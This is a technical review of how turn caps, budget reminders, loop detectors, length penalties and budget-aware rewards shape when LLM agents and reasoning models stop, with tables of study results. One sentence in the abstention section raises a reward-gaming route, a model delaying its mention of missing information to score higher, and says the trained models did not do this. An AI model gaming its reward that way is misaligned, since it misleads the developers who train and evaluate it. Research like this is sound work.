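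Agents with an extendable turn limit cost 12% to 24% less to run than agents given the extended maximum from the start, and solved about as many tasks. This saving is better evidence for the effect of telling the agent its limit than for the value of extensions, because an agent told that it has 52 turns may start wrapping up sooner than one told that it has 64. Gao and Peng instead credit the saving to extra turns going only to the tasks that need them. But under a fixed limit, easy tasks also end as soon as the agent finishes them, and hard tasks get the same maximum either way.

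### Telling the agent what is left

To estimate the effect of the reminders, Gao and Peng took the unlimited runs, which had no reminders, and counted every run longer than the cap as a failure. With a cap of 44 turns, Claude would have solved 24 tasks without reminders, but it solved 60 when it could see the limit. With a cap at its own 25th percentile, GPT-4.1 improved from 24 tasks to 49. With the looser cap at the 75th percentile, the estimated gain was 3 to 11 tasks per model. These gains may be overstated, because an agent that produced no patch could have up to three attempts at a task, while the recount allowed only one.

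Under the tightest cap, Gemini solved 26 tasks with reminders and an estimated 20 without. Even with reminders, it ended with no patch in 63 of 100 tasks. A reminder only helps an agent that can finish in fewer steps, or at least submit what it has before the limit.

Other benchmarks also show agents how much of their budget they have used. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* added the number of commands used so far to each tool result because, without it, agents tended to use up the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. The scaffold in *CodeClash* showed agents how many turns and dollars they had used, along with the limits.

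Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token countdown for its own models. A developer sets a total, such as 64,000 tokens, that covers the model's thinking, tool calls, tool results and output, and Anthropic's servers insert a countdown into the conversation. Anthropic says the budget is advisory and meant to help the model set priorities and "finish gracefully", so a developer who needs a firm limit must enforce one separately. The effect of a budget notice from the scaffold also depends on how the model already responds to such numbers, which training can change.

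### When a bigger budget doesn't help

A higher cap does very little for agents that stop too soon. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, giving it a search engine and a tool for opening web pages. They varied how many times the agent could call each tool, and in one version they also showed it a running count of the calls used and remaining.

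| Limit per tool | Budget shown? | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the limit tenfold less than doubled the number of searches. The agent usually stopped because it judged that it had found the answer or was stuck, with most of its allowance unused. With the display, a limit of 10 gave about the same accuracy as a limit of 100 without it, at 31% lower cost. When the limit was 10 in both cases, however, the display raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. It led the agent to use its calls better and make slightly more of them, so it didn't make the agent stop earlier.

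With a limit of 100, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The display came with advice about how to search when much or little of the budget remained, and this advice may explain part of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues then built a larger system called BATS, which adds a plan and a verifier. The verifier checks a proposed answer against each clue in the question. Based on that check and the remaining budget, it accepts the answer, continues the same search or tries a different approach. With 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly when it kept searching after the verifier had accepted an answer and chose among the candidates at the end. When it stopped at the first accepted answer, it answered 18.7% correctly, about a quarter fewer.

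### Dividing a budget among several attempts

A scaffold can also give up on one line of work without ending the run. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built a method of this kind called the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT). It keeps several partly finished lines of research as branches of a tree. After each tool call, the same model judges how much the new result has helped and adjusts the branch's value up or down. The scaffold then picks a branch to continue, with a probability proportional to

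V^(1/r),

where V is the branch's value and r is the share of the budget left (of tokens or tool calls, whichever is scarcer). Suppose two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4. The better one gets the next step 67% of the time with the whole budget left, 80% with half left and 94% with a quarter left. The search explores at first and commits to its best branch as the budget runs down. If the tool calls run out or the tokens run low before any branch has produced an answer, the scaffold makes the model answer from the most promising branch.

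Li and colleagues compared BAVT with running the agent repeatedly until the budget ran out and taking the most common answer. On four sets of questions that require several searches, GPT-OSS-20B with BAVT and five tool calls gave an exactly matching answer 33.8% of the time. The comparison method reached 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with twenty. Because that method counted only completed runs, some of BAVT's advantage at the smallest budget may come from the forced answer.

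In a test of the separate parts with ten tool calls, the tree search beat repeated runs only when it used value estimates. Repeated runs scored 26.8%, while a tree that chose its branches at random scored 21.5% because it spread its few calls over dead ends. Adding the value estimates raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and also adjusting for the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%.

The most recent test of this idea, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues' *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), uses much stronger models on much longer tasks. Its controller reviews what the run has established, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and either assigns the work or stops. The controller's own calls count against the budget, and Dahal and colleagues report that this overhead can make results worse when the budget is small. On a benchmark where agents reconstruct whole programs,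 with an allowance of 1,200 model calls, GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of tests on average, compared with 63.7% using a simpler controller that made each decision in a single call. The two controllers also differed in how they stored and retrieved earlier work, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from weighing the budget.

### Stopping when nothing changes

A loop detector checks for signs that a run has stopped making progress. The simplest kind looks for repetition. If the agent without the database password sends the same login command four times and gets the same error, the scaffold can end the run without interpreting the command or the error. This rule misses an agent that fails in a slightly different way each time. In one of Gao and Peng's unlimited runs, Gemini misread an error message and spent dozens of turns rewriting the same function, creating new errors, undoing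 its changes and trying again. It submitted a wrong repair after 82 turns. Under the 75th-percentile cap, it solved the same task in 35 turns.

A broader detector needs some measure of progress. Macedo gives the example of a loop that writes tests for a program and stops after two rounds without an increase in the share of code tested. Many tasks have no such measure, or have one that stays flat while the agent does useful preparation. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a controller that runs alongside an unmodified coding agent. The controller can mistake a difficult but productive task for a failure loop, so it redirects the agent before stopping it and leaves uncertain cases alone. It made agents cheaper to run while largely preserving their success rate, but it also reuses lessons from earlier tasks and removes unneeded tools, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of loop detection.

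When a system repeatedly revises a text, the scaffold can check whether the text's meaning is still changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested this on a loop in which one model writes an answer, another criticizes it and the first revises it, normally for six rounds. A small separate model turns each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The loop ends when the distance between successive drafts is below 0.06 twice in a row. For the yes-or-no question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop ended after the fourth draft. The answer grew from 16 words to 162 over those four drafts.

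On 60 test questions, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, with no detectable change in quality. Two much cruder rules did better:

| Stopping rule | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning has stopped changing | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after three rounds | −53% | +0.001 |
| Keep the first draft | −86% | +0.030 |
| Stop on meaning, critic's approval or a judge's score | +129% | −0.004 |
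| Wait for the critic's approval | 0% | 0.000 |

The judge made the loop more expensive because it had to read every draft. The critic saved nothing because the loops that waited for its approval all ran for six rounds. The questions were short and often needed no revision, so Shrivastava suggests testing the method on longer documents, where later drafts might help. Always picking the highest-scoring of the six drafts would raise the score by 0.115, although some of that gain is luck because the scores are noisy.

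Even on longer texts, a draft may stop changing while it is still wrong, and the rule detects only that further rounds are changing little. It also seems poorly suited to code, where a one-character change can decide whether the tests pass but barely affect the text's meaning.

### What only a cap guarantees

Shrivastava proves that a cap on rounds always ends the writing loop. The round counter goes up by one each time, and the scaffold stops at the maximum regardless of any other signal. A learned stopping rule can't offer this guarantee, because it fails whenever the model misjudges its situation. Li and colleagues prove that BAVT will very probably reach an answer if the budget is large enough, but their proof assumes that there is a path on which every step makes progress, and a hopeless task has no such path.

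A limit restricts only what the scaffold counts. A limit of 20 rounds allows 400 if each round can start another loop of 20, so Macedo recommends capping the combined total for nested loops. A token limit that leaves out cached text can let the bill exceed the intended amount. Step and cost limits also don't prevent harm that happens before they are reached. For example, an agent that cancels a customer's flight before checking for a seat on the next one will probably do so well before it reaches any limit.

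A step count also doesn't indicate why a run should stop. By step 50, one coding agent may have finished the repair and begun polishing it, another may still be trying to get past a missing password, and a third may be one edit away from passing the tests, but a 50-step cap stops all three.

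## What do length penalties teach a reasoning model?

Unlike a hard cap, which cuts a model off from outside, a length penalty trains the model to stop sooner by lowering its reward as its output grows. Researchers have tested these penalties mainly on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and mainly on single mathematics problems rather than whole agent runs. Several models trained this way wrote 50% to 77% fewer tokens, some with no loss of average accuracy. But a length penalty only discourages long output, and gives the model no information about whether a problem is easy, hard or hopeless.

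### What each penalty charges for

The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

score = C − λ × length,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the stopping condition, this gives the cost of continuing a value above zero. With λ at 0.0001, another 2,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. On an easy problem they may well do so. On a hard problem they may add only 10 points, and training then discourages them even though the problem can be solved.

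Other versions differ mostly in which tokens they charge for. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and penalized any distance from it:

score = C − 0.0003 × |target − length|.

An answer that is 500 tokens too short loses as much as one that is 500 too long. They called the resulting model L1-Exact. They then trained it further into L1-Max, which treats the target as a ceiling:

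score = C × (0.5 + α × (target − length)), kept between 0 and 1.

Here, a right answer at exactly the target length scores 0.5, and a shorter one scores more. A right answer slightly over the target still scores more than a wrong one.

A penalty can also compare each answer with others to the same question, as the Kimi team did when it trained its k1.5 model in early 2025. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) has a version that applies only to right answers:

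score = 1 − w × (length − average length of right answers) / (their standard deviation).

The weight w depends on the question's difficulty, and wrong answers get no length term. The target length comes from the model's own correct answers, so nobody has to choose it.

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalizes only answers near the maximum length. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows linearly to −1 at 20,480. Truncation, an even cruder method, cuts off any answer that passes a fixed limit during training and gives it a score of zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used it in *DLER* with a limit of 4,000 tokens.

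### Three answers to one question

Suppose a model answers a question three times, in 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. GRPO reinforces answers that score above the group's average. The table shows how far each answer scores above or below that average, in order of length, for three patterns of right and wrong answers. The plain penalty is 0.0001 per token, and the relative penalty has a weight of 0.2. Both L1 versions use a target of 2,000 tokens, with α at 0.0003. The DAPO penalty starts at 2,000 tokens and peaks at 4,000, and truncation is at 2,500. DAPO normally scores wrong answers −1, so its penalty is halved here to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

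| Penalty | Wrong, right, right | Wrong, wrong, right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.67, +0.33, +0.33 | −0.33, −0.33, +0.67 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Plain | −0.57, +0.33, +0.23 | −0.23, −0.33, +0.57 | +0.10, 0, −0.10 |
| L1-Exact | −0.77, +0.53, +0.23 | −0.43, −0.13, +0.57 | −0.10, +0.20, −0.10 |
| L1-Max | −0.23, +0.27, −0.03 | −0.07, −0.07, +0.13 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Relative to right answers | −0.67, +0.53, +0.13 | −0.33, −0.33, +0.67 | 0, 0, 0 |
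| DAPO | −0.58, +0.42, +0.17 | −0.25, −0.25, +0.50 | +0.08, +0.08, −0.17 |
| Truncation | −0.33, +0.67, −0.33 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two answers are right, every penalty favors the 2,000-token one, as intended. Truncation treats the correct 3,000-token answer the same as the wrong one, and L1-Max also makes that correct answer slightly less likely.

The second pattern, in which only the longest attempt succeeds, is typical of a hard question. Most of the penalties still reinforce that attempt, but truncation gives it a score of zero like the others, so the model learns nothing from the one time it solved the problem.

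The all-wrong pattern is the closest to a hopeless task. The plain penalty rewards the quickest wrong answer, L1-Exact rewards the wrong answer of the requested length, and three of the penalties give no training signal. None rewards the model for reporting that it can't solve the problem. GRPO usually divides by the spread of the scores, which turns the plain penalty's +0.10 and −0.10 into about +1.22 and −1.22, so when every answer is wrong, even a tiny penalty can produce a large training signal based only on length.

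### What researchers use now

DAPO's penalty is still in use. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) applied it in every training run, increasing the penalty over a span of 2,048 tokens. For its experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, *ReSPO* (2026) used a version that starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at the response limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts it to whole agent runs with a stated budget. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a company's model trained with L1's rewards, using the exact target for about 300 steps and then the ceiling for about 100. These are research runs and one technical report, so they may not reflect what the largest developers do.

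Newer length penalties aim to preserve useful reasoning. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) applies the penalty only once a large enough share of the model's answers in a group are correct. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalizes only answers longer than the median correct answer, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contributed least. The motive for such changes, according to *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), is that a penalty on total length lowers the reward for a necessary step as much as for a pointless one.

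Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, adjust the price during training instead of fixing it. The developer sets an average budget B, and each answer scores

C − λ × (length − B) / B,

with no length charge for answers within the budget. After each batch of answers, λ rises if the average length was over the budget and falls if it was under. Once the model keeps within the budget, λ can drop to zero, and training then rewards correctness alone. A ceiling on λ ensures that a long right answer never scores below a short wrong one.

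When the researchers removed the exemption for answers within the budget, so that every token saved below the budget earned extra reward, answers became extremely short early in training and the accuracy reward fell sharply. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this kind of collapse as a common result of length penalties.

### Accuracy before and after

The table shows results for DLER and LACONIC on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that these models mostly solve, and on AIME 2024, a harder set from a competition for strong American school students. Token counts are averages over all the mathematics benchmarks in each study. Model names are shortened. The two DeepSeek models are small models trained on the output of the full DeepSeek-R1.

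| Model | Method | Tokens per answer | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DLER | 10,499 → 2,466 | 84.3% → 87.0% | 29.8% → 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DLER | 7,747 → 2,405 | 93.6% → 94.2% | 55.4% → 55.6% |
| Nemotron-8B | DLER | 5,996 → 2,735 | 95.4% → 95.0% | 66.4% → 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | LACONIC | 9,940 → 2,914 | 82.9% → 81.9% | 30.0% → 24.2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | LACONIC | 5,176 → 2,462 | 85.9% → 85.6% | 38.8% → 34.8% |

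LACONIC cut DeepScaleR's token use by 52% and lowered its accuracy from 51.1% to 50.3%, averaged over the paper's four benchmarks. But accuracy rose four points on one benchmark and fell four on AIME.

The penalty may not have caused those AIME losses. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained each model with ordinary GRPO and no length penalty, DeepScaleR fell further on AIME, to 29.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B fell to 25.8%. The researchers limited answers to about 4,000 tokens during training, while DeepScaleR had been using about 8,100 on AIME, so the limit itself may have caused much of the loss. Their mathematical guarantee is too weak to settle the question, because it only bounds the loss in success rate at the budget divided by the maximum length. For a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, that permits a loss of 50 percentage points.

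The DLER study argues that poor training methods cause most of the loss of accuracy usually blamed on length penalties. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored zero on almost half the questions, mostly because they ran past the length limit, so the model learned mainly from easy questions. Liu, Dong and colleagues replaced questions on which all 16 answers scored the same. They also scaled scores over the whole batch rather than within each question's 16 answers, and let training raise the probability of unlikely words by more at each update. Many of the words affected by this last change, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", often open a new line of reasoning.

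One comparison kept the truncation limit and changed only the scaling. With ordinary GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME kept falling. With scaling over the batch, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at a similar length. So the same penalty can do more or less harm depending on the rest of the training.

### Do hard problems suffer?

LACONIC provides the clearest evidence of harm because it tested different token budgets and changed nothing else. Cutting DeepScaleR's budget from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens lowered its score from 85.6% to 83.8% on MATH and from 34.8% to 28.1% on AIME, which is harder. The model lost about a fiftieth of its correct answers on MATH and about a fifth on AIME. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the AIME drop is uncertain.

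DLER's AIME results suggest the opposite, since two of its three models kept or improved their scores with about a quarter of the tokens or less. However, the study compares them with the models before any of this training, so extra practice on mathematics may have hidden a loss in accuracy from the length limit. DeepScaleR, which trained the same starting model on the same problems but allowed up to 24,000 tokens, gives a rough idea of what the 1.5B model could have gained without such a tight limit. In the LACONIC tests, DeepScaleR scored 38.8% on AIME, compared with 34.4% for the DLER version, which did slightly better on MATH. The two studies measured the starting model's AIME score almost identically, which makes the comparison more credible, though the training recipes also differed in other ways.

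Nemotron-8B, the strongest of the three models, lost accuracy on AIME. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to the public training problems, which were probably too easy for it. They recovered the accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the training changes to the original model, at reduced strength. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME and still used 46% fewer tokens overall.

Results for DAPO's milder penalty are also mixed. In *DAPO*, adding it to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model raised AIME accuracy from 38% to 41%. *VL Norm* (2025) tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model that had to combine numbers to reach a target, and found that it produced the shortest answers but limited performance. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) concludes that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers accuracy. The evidence so far suggests that a developer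 can shorten reasoning on routine problems with little loss of accuracy, but should check the hardest problems separately, because an overall average may not show a drop in accuracy on them.

### Is a shorter answer better judged?

Shorter reasoning would suggest better judgment if the model saved tokens mainly where they were useless. There is some evidence of this. On AIME, the original DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 736 steps when it was wrong and 245 when it was right. After DLER training, those averages fell to 131 and 108, so the largest savings came from answers that would probably have failed anyway.

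But the model still gave a wrong answer on about 44% of its attempts, as before. The user gets the wrong answer sooner, with no warning that the model was stuck. Faster answers have some value because they leave time for several attempts. The DLER version of the 7B model answered in 24 seconds on average, compared with 93 for the original. Extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify a correct answer, such as running a set of tests on a program.

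Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested judgment more directly, using questions that a model should decline to answer. Some were school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to stop as soon as it noticed. Reasoning models still wrote at least as much on these questions as on answerable ones. They typically noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on, sometimes guessing a value for the missing number.

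The researchers' reward, called SURE, charges only for what comes after that point. Another model reads the reasoning and finds the first sentence, number k out of n, that mentions missing information. The score is

0.5 + 0.5 × C − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where C is 1 for a right answer or a correct refusal. If the model notices the gap in sentence 10 and continues to sentence 40 before declining, it scores 0.63. If it stops at sentence 12, it scores 0.92. A model could cheat by putting off the mention of the gap, but the trained models raised it at about the same point as before or earlier.

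The study trained three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion with each of three rewards: this one, correctness alone, and correctness plus a plain length penalty. A correct refusal counted as correct under every reward. The table gives the average results.

| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable questions | Tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
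| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

SURE shortened reasoning by 44% and improved abstention, the ability to decline when no answer is possible. The abstract reports an average improvement of 14.7%, while the results section reports that the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by 17.5 points. All three rewards improved abstention, including the one for correctness alone, which hardly changed the length of the reasoning. The models seem to have learned to decline mainly because declining earned a reward. The plain length penalty shortened reasoning the most by far, but it made reasoning nearly the same length for answerable and unanswerable questions and lost the most correct answers.

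Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the smaller models could still reason at length when a prompt called the task very important and asked for detail. On unanswerable questions, the models trained with the plain penalty added 103 tokens, compared with 354 for SURE and 293 before training. The researchers read this as a loss of flexibility. Relative to usual length, though, the penalized models' increase was larger than the original models', at roughly 40% compared with less than a quarter. (These shares are approximate because the usual lengths include the 8-billion-parameter model.) The penalized models still responded to the request, but they usually reasoned so briefly that even with the increase they produced far less reasoning.

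### Ending too soon and running on

A model can end some answers too early and run on in others, and a penalty on total length pushes the model to shorten both. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi et al., 2026) treats these as separate faults with separate training signals. It starts from on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the word-by-word predictions of a frozen copy of itself that has seen the reference solution. This method produced both faults even though it has no length penalty.

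To test whether a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was stopping too early, researchers gave it 500 problems. It failed on 236, and a teacher that could see the solutions solved 210 of those. In 93 of the 210 cases, the model's answer was shorter than the teacher's. The researchers removed the end marker from those 93 answers and let the teacher continue them, and 34 became correct. They call this direct evidence that the model had stopped too soon, but the model might not have corrected as many without seeing the solutions.

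Their method, Termination-Aware OPSD, adds one training signal to prevent early endings and another to prevent overruns. The first trains the model's total probability across all end markers to match the teacher's at each point. Ordinary training treats the end marker as one word among many thousands, so the decision to stop gets little weight. For the second, the researchers collected the model's own answers in which a passage appeared at least three times. Training then made the third appearance less likely in that context, without discouraging the same words elsewhere.

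On three mathematics competitions, the smallest model gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers that ran to the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation alone | 23.0% | 7.6% |
| With the stop-or-continue signal | 26.3% | 6.5% |
| With the repetition signal | 23.7% | 2.9% |
| With both | 27.8% | 4.8% |

The signal against early endings produced most of the gain in accuracy, and the signal against repetition produced most of the reduction in overruns. With both signals, short wrong answers to AIME problems that the teacher could solve fell from 46 of 360 attempts to 11. The average answer length barely changed, from 5,219 tokens to 5,198, because some answers became longer and others shorter, so average length alone would not have shown the effect of the training.

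The gain over self-distillation fell from 3.7 points for the model with 4 billion parameters to 1.3 for the one with 8 billion. All the tests used mathematics problems, with the models' extended thinking mode turned off. Every problem had an answer, so the models learned when to finish a solution but had no chance to learn when to report that no answer exists.

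## Can an agent be trained to work within a stated budget?

A length penalty makes a model briefer on every task, but users often want a specific limit that varies by task. Training can teach a model to respect such limits if the scaffold states the budget and the reward depends on keeping to it. Tom Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford tested this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. With most of the rewards they tried, agents solved more tasks within budget than agents trained only to succeed, and the better agents also adapted to budgets not seen in training. The agents mostly learned to pace their work, and there is little evidence that they learned to recognize a task they could not finish.

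### Stating the budget

At the start of each run, the scaffold shows the agent its total budget. After every turn, it adds a line with the amount left, such as 7 of 10 steps. If the agent exceeds the budget, the line shows by how much.

Lamb and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent writes short Python programs to run errands in imitation apps, such as ones for music or payments. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid of rooms and doors and sees only the nearest squares ahead. Each AppWorld budget limited either steps, calls to the apps' functions (API calls), or generated tokens, including reasoning, while BabyAI budgets limited turns. Each agent learned to handle one kind of budget in one environment, which made eight combinations of model and budget type.

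Each training task came with a budget drawn at random from a set of six. For AppWorld, the researchers set the six budgets from the usage of an agent trained only to succeed, ranging from its 1st percentile to its 90th. The larger model's step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. The agent trained only to succeed almost never finished within 10 steps, so an agent has to work differently to meet the tightest budget. The researchers trained with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by a run's length, and each group consisted of eight attempts at the same task under the same budget.

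The evaluation scored the agents on two measures. Within-budget success is the share of runs that solve the task without exceeding the budget. Natural compliance is the share of runs that end within the budget when nothing cuts them off, whether or not they solve the task. If 50 of 100 runs succeed within budget, 20 fail within budget and 30 go over, within-budget success is 50% and natural compliance is 70%.

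### What is a late success worth?

The ten budget rewards in the study differ mainly in how they score a run that exceeds its budget. In the table, S is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure, and c is the amount used divided by the budget. In the examples, the budget is 10 steps.

| Reward | Score | Success at step 8 | Failure at step 8 | Success at step 11 | Failure at step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
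| Trunc | S, with the run cut off at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | S within budget, 0 beyond it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | S within budget, −1 beyond it | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | S − c/2 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.45 | −1 |
| Sigmoid | S − σ(2c − 2) | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.45 | −0.88 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | beyond budget, S + 1 − 2σ(2c − 2) | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.76 |
| Linear-Mag | beyond budget, S − (c − 1)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.50 |
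| Exp-Mag | beyond budget, S × e^(−2(c − 1)) | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Rate | beyond budget, S − price | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Dual | beyond budget, S − (c − 1)/2 − price | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | −1 |

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, so the penalty increases smoothly instead of in one jump. When a formula applies only beyond the budget, a run within budget scores S. The linear deductions stop growing at twice the budget. Linear-Mag adapts the penalty from *DAPO* so that it begins at the stated budget.

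Rate and Dual each have a separate penalty weight that is learned for each budget. The weight rises while more than 5% of the runs at that budget exceed it and falls when fewer do. With the larger model's settings, the weight goes up by 0.027 per update if half the runs go over budget. The table shows both rewards at their highest penalty weight, 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual.

Under Gate, a success at step 11 and a failure at step 8 both score 0. Under Gate-Neg, the late success scores −1, so the agent does better to stop within budget without completing the task. Gate-Neg is the only reward in the table that can score a late success below a failure within budget.

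This difference changes what an agent should do near the limit. Suppose it has used most of its token budget, and one more attempt will either solve the task in time, with probability q, or go over budget and fail. Stopping scores 0. Under Gate, the attempt has an expected score of q, so it is always worth making. Under Gate-Neg, the expected score is q − (1 − q), which is positive only if q is above one half. An agent trained with Gate-Neg should therefore skip an attempt with a 40% chance of success, which means giving up on some tasks it could have solved.

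### Which rewards worked best?

The untrained models did poorly even with generous budgets. With 36 steps, the larger one solved 37% of the AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Showing these models how much of the budget they had left was evidently not enough, although similar notices had helped much larger models finish in time. Training on success alone improved the results, but the resulting agent spent about the same amount whatever the budget. It saw the same budget notices as the others, but its training gave it no incentive to act on them.

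To compare the rewards, Lamb and colleagues took the best within-budget success at each budget and measured how far each method fell short of it. They averaged these gaps, which they call regret, over all eight combinations.

| Reward | Mean regret (percentage points) | Budgets where it came within 2 points of the best | Budgets where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% | 10.8% |
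| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3% | 11.6% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 39.2% | 14.0% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 22.9% | 7.8% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% | 16.1% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 26.0% | 3.1% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% | 6.6% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 6.5% | 3.1% |

The order among the leading methods may be luck, because most of the comparisons rest on a single training run per method and setting. When the researchers repeated the Linear-Mag training from two other random starting points, within-budget success varied by about ten points at intermediate budgets. Sigmoid-Gate varied by only a few points and generally stayed ahead of Linear-Mag, except where the budget was loose. This is good reason to avoid Linear-Mag, and the cause of its weaker results may be that a success one step late still earns 0.95. A developer can't conclude much from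 the 0.4 points between Dual and Gate, but Gate is much simpler.

Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, which its harsher penalty is meant to encourage, but its regret was 2.7 points larger than Gate's. Lamb and colleagues suspect that the agent becomes hesitant near the limit, as the arithmetic above would predict, though they did not test that explanation. Gate makes more sense if the scaffold cuts runs off at the limit, because overruns are then impossible and Gate makes better use of the budget, while Gate-Neg suits cases where nothing enforces the limit. No agent complied every time, so a strict limit still needs a hard cap.

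### Why let training runs go over?

Trunc and Gate both score a run 1 if it succeeds within budget and 0 otherwise. The only difference is that Gate lets a run continue past the budget during training. Gate's regret was less than half of Trunc's.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed in time and six go over. The six score below the group's average, so training makes everything the agent did in those runs less likely. Under Gate, that includes what it did at steps 11, 12 and 13. Under Trunc, those steps never happen, so the agent gets no practice at being over budget. The scaffold forces an agent trained with Trunc to keep to every budget during training, so its compliance there isn't evidence that it would stop on its own.

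This explains why Trunc should be worse for compliance, but it is less obvious why it should affect regret, which measures success within the budget. An agent may have the same wasteful habits before and after the limit, such as looking up the same documentation again. If so, more examples from after the limit would help training discourage those habits in both places. Chance may also account for part of the gap. Training with Trunc does take less compute, because the model never has to generate the extra steps.

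Letting attempts continue past the budget also helps when none succeeds within it. If all eight attempts go over and one solves the task at step 11, Gate scores them all 0 and the model learns nothing. Dual and Sigmoid-Gate score the solved attempt higher than the others, so training reinforces a solution that the agent could later learn to reach a step sooner. If all eight fail, four after 12 steps and four after 20, Dual deducts 0.1 from the shorter attempts and 0.5 from the longer ones, which puts the shorter ones 0.2 above average. Dual also penalizes each attempt for going over at all, but that penalty is the same for all eight and cancels out. Rate has only that penalty, so it gives all eight the same score. This may be why adding a penalty for the size of the overrun improved on Rate so much.

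However, a penalty that grows with the size of the overrun isn't necessary to keep overruns small. Agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg generally exceeded the budget by comparatively little when they did go over, although neither reward distinguishes a small overrun from a large one.

### What the agents learned to do

When the budget limited steps, the clearest change was that agents did more in each step. A step in AppWorld is one block of code, which can contain several API calls. In runs that stayed within budget, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32 steps. The agent trained only to succeed made about one call per step whatever the budget.

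When the budget was measured in steps, all the agents were instructed to combine calls. But the general AppWorld prompt also told them to write small pieces of code, explore the data widely and verify every part of the task before finishing. Budget training seems to have taught them which advice to follow when they had few steps. Lamb and colleagues didn't test the prompts and the training separately, so the results show only their combined effect.

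BabyAI agents also learned to combine several actions in one turn. One agent with a budget of seven turns planned a route that it expected to take five turns, sent seven moves in a single turn to reach the second door, and finished after four turns. The drawback of combining actions is that the agent doesn't see the result of one before it makes the next. In AppWorld, an agent with two of its 15 steps left decided to put several delete operations into one block of code. This saves steps, but if the first deletion reveals a mistake, the agent sees it only after the rest have run.

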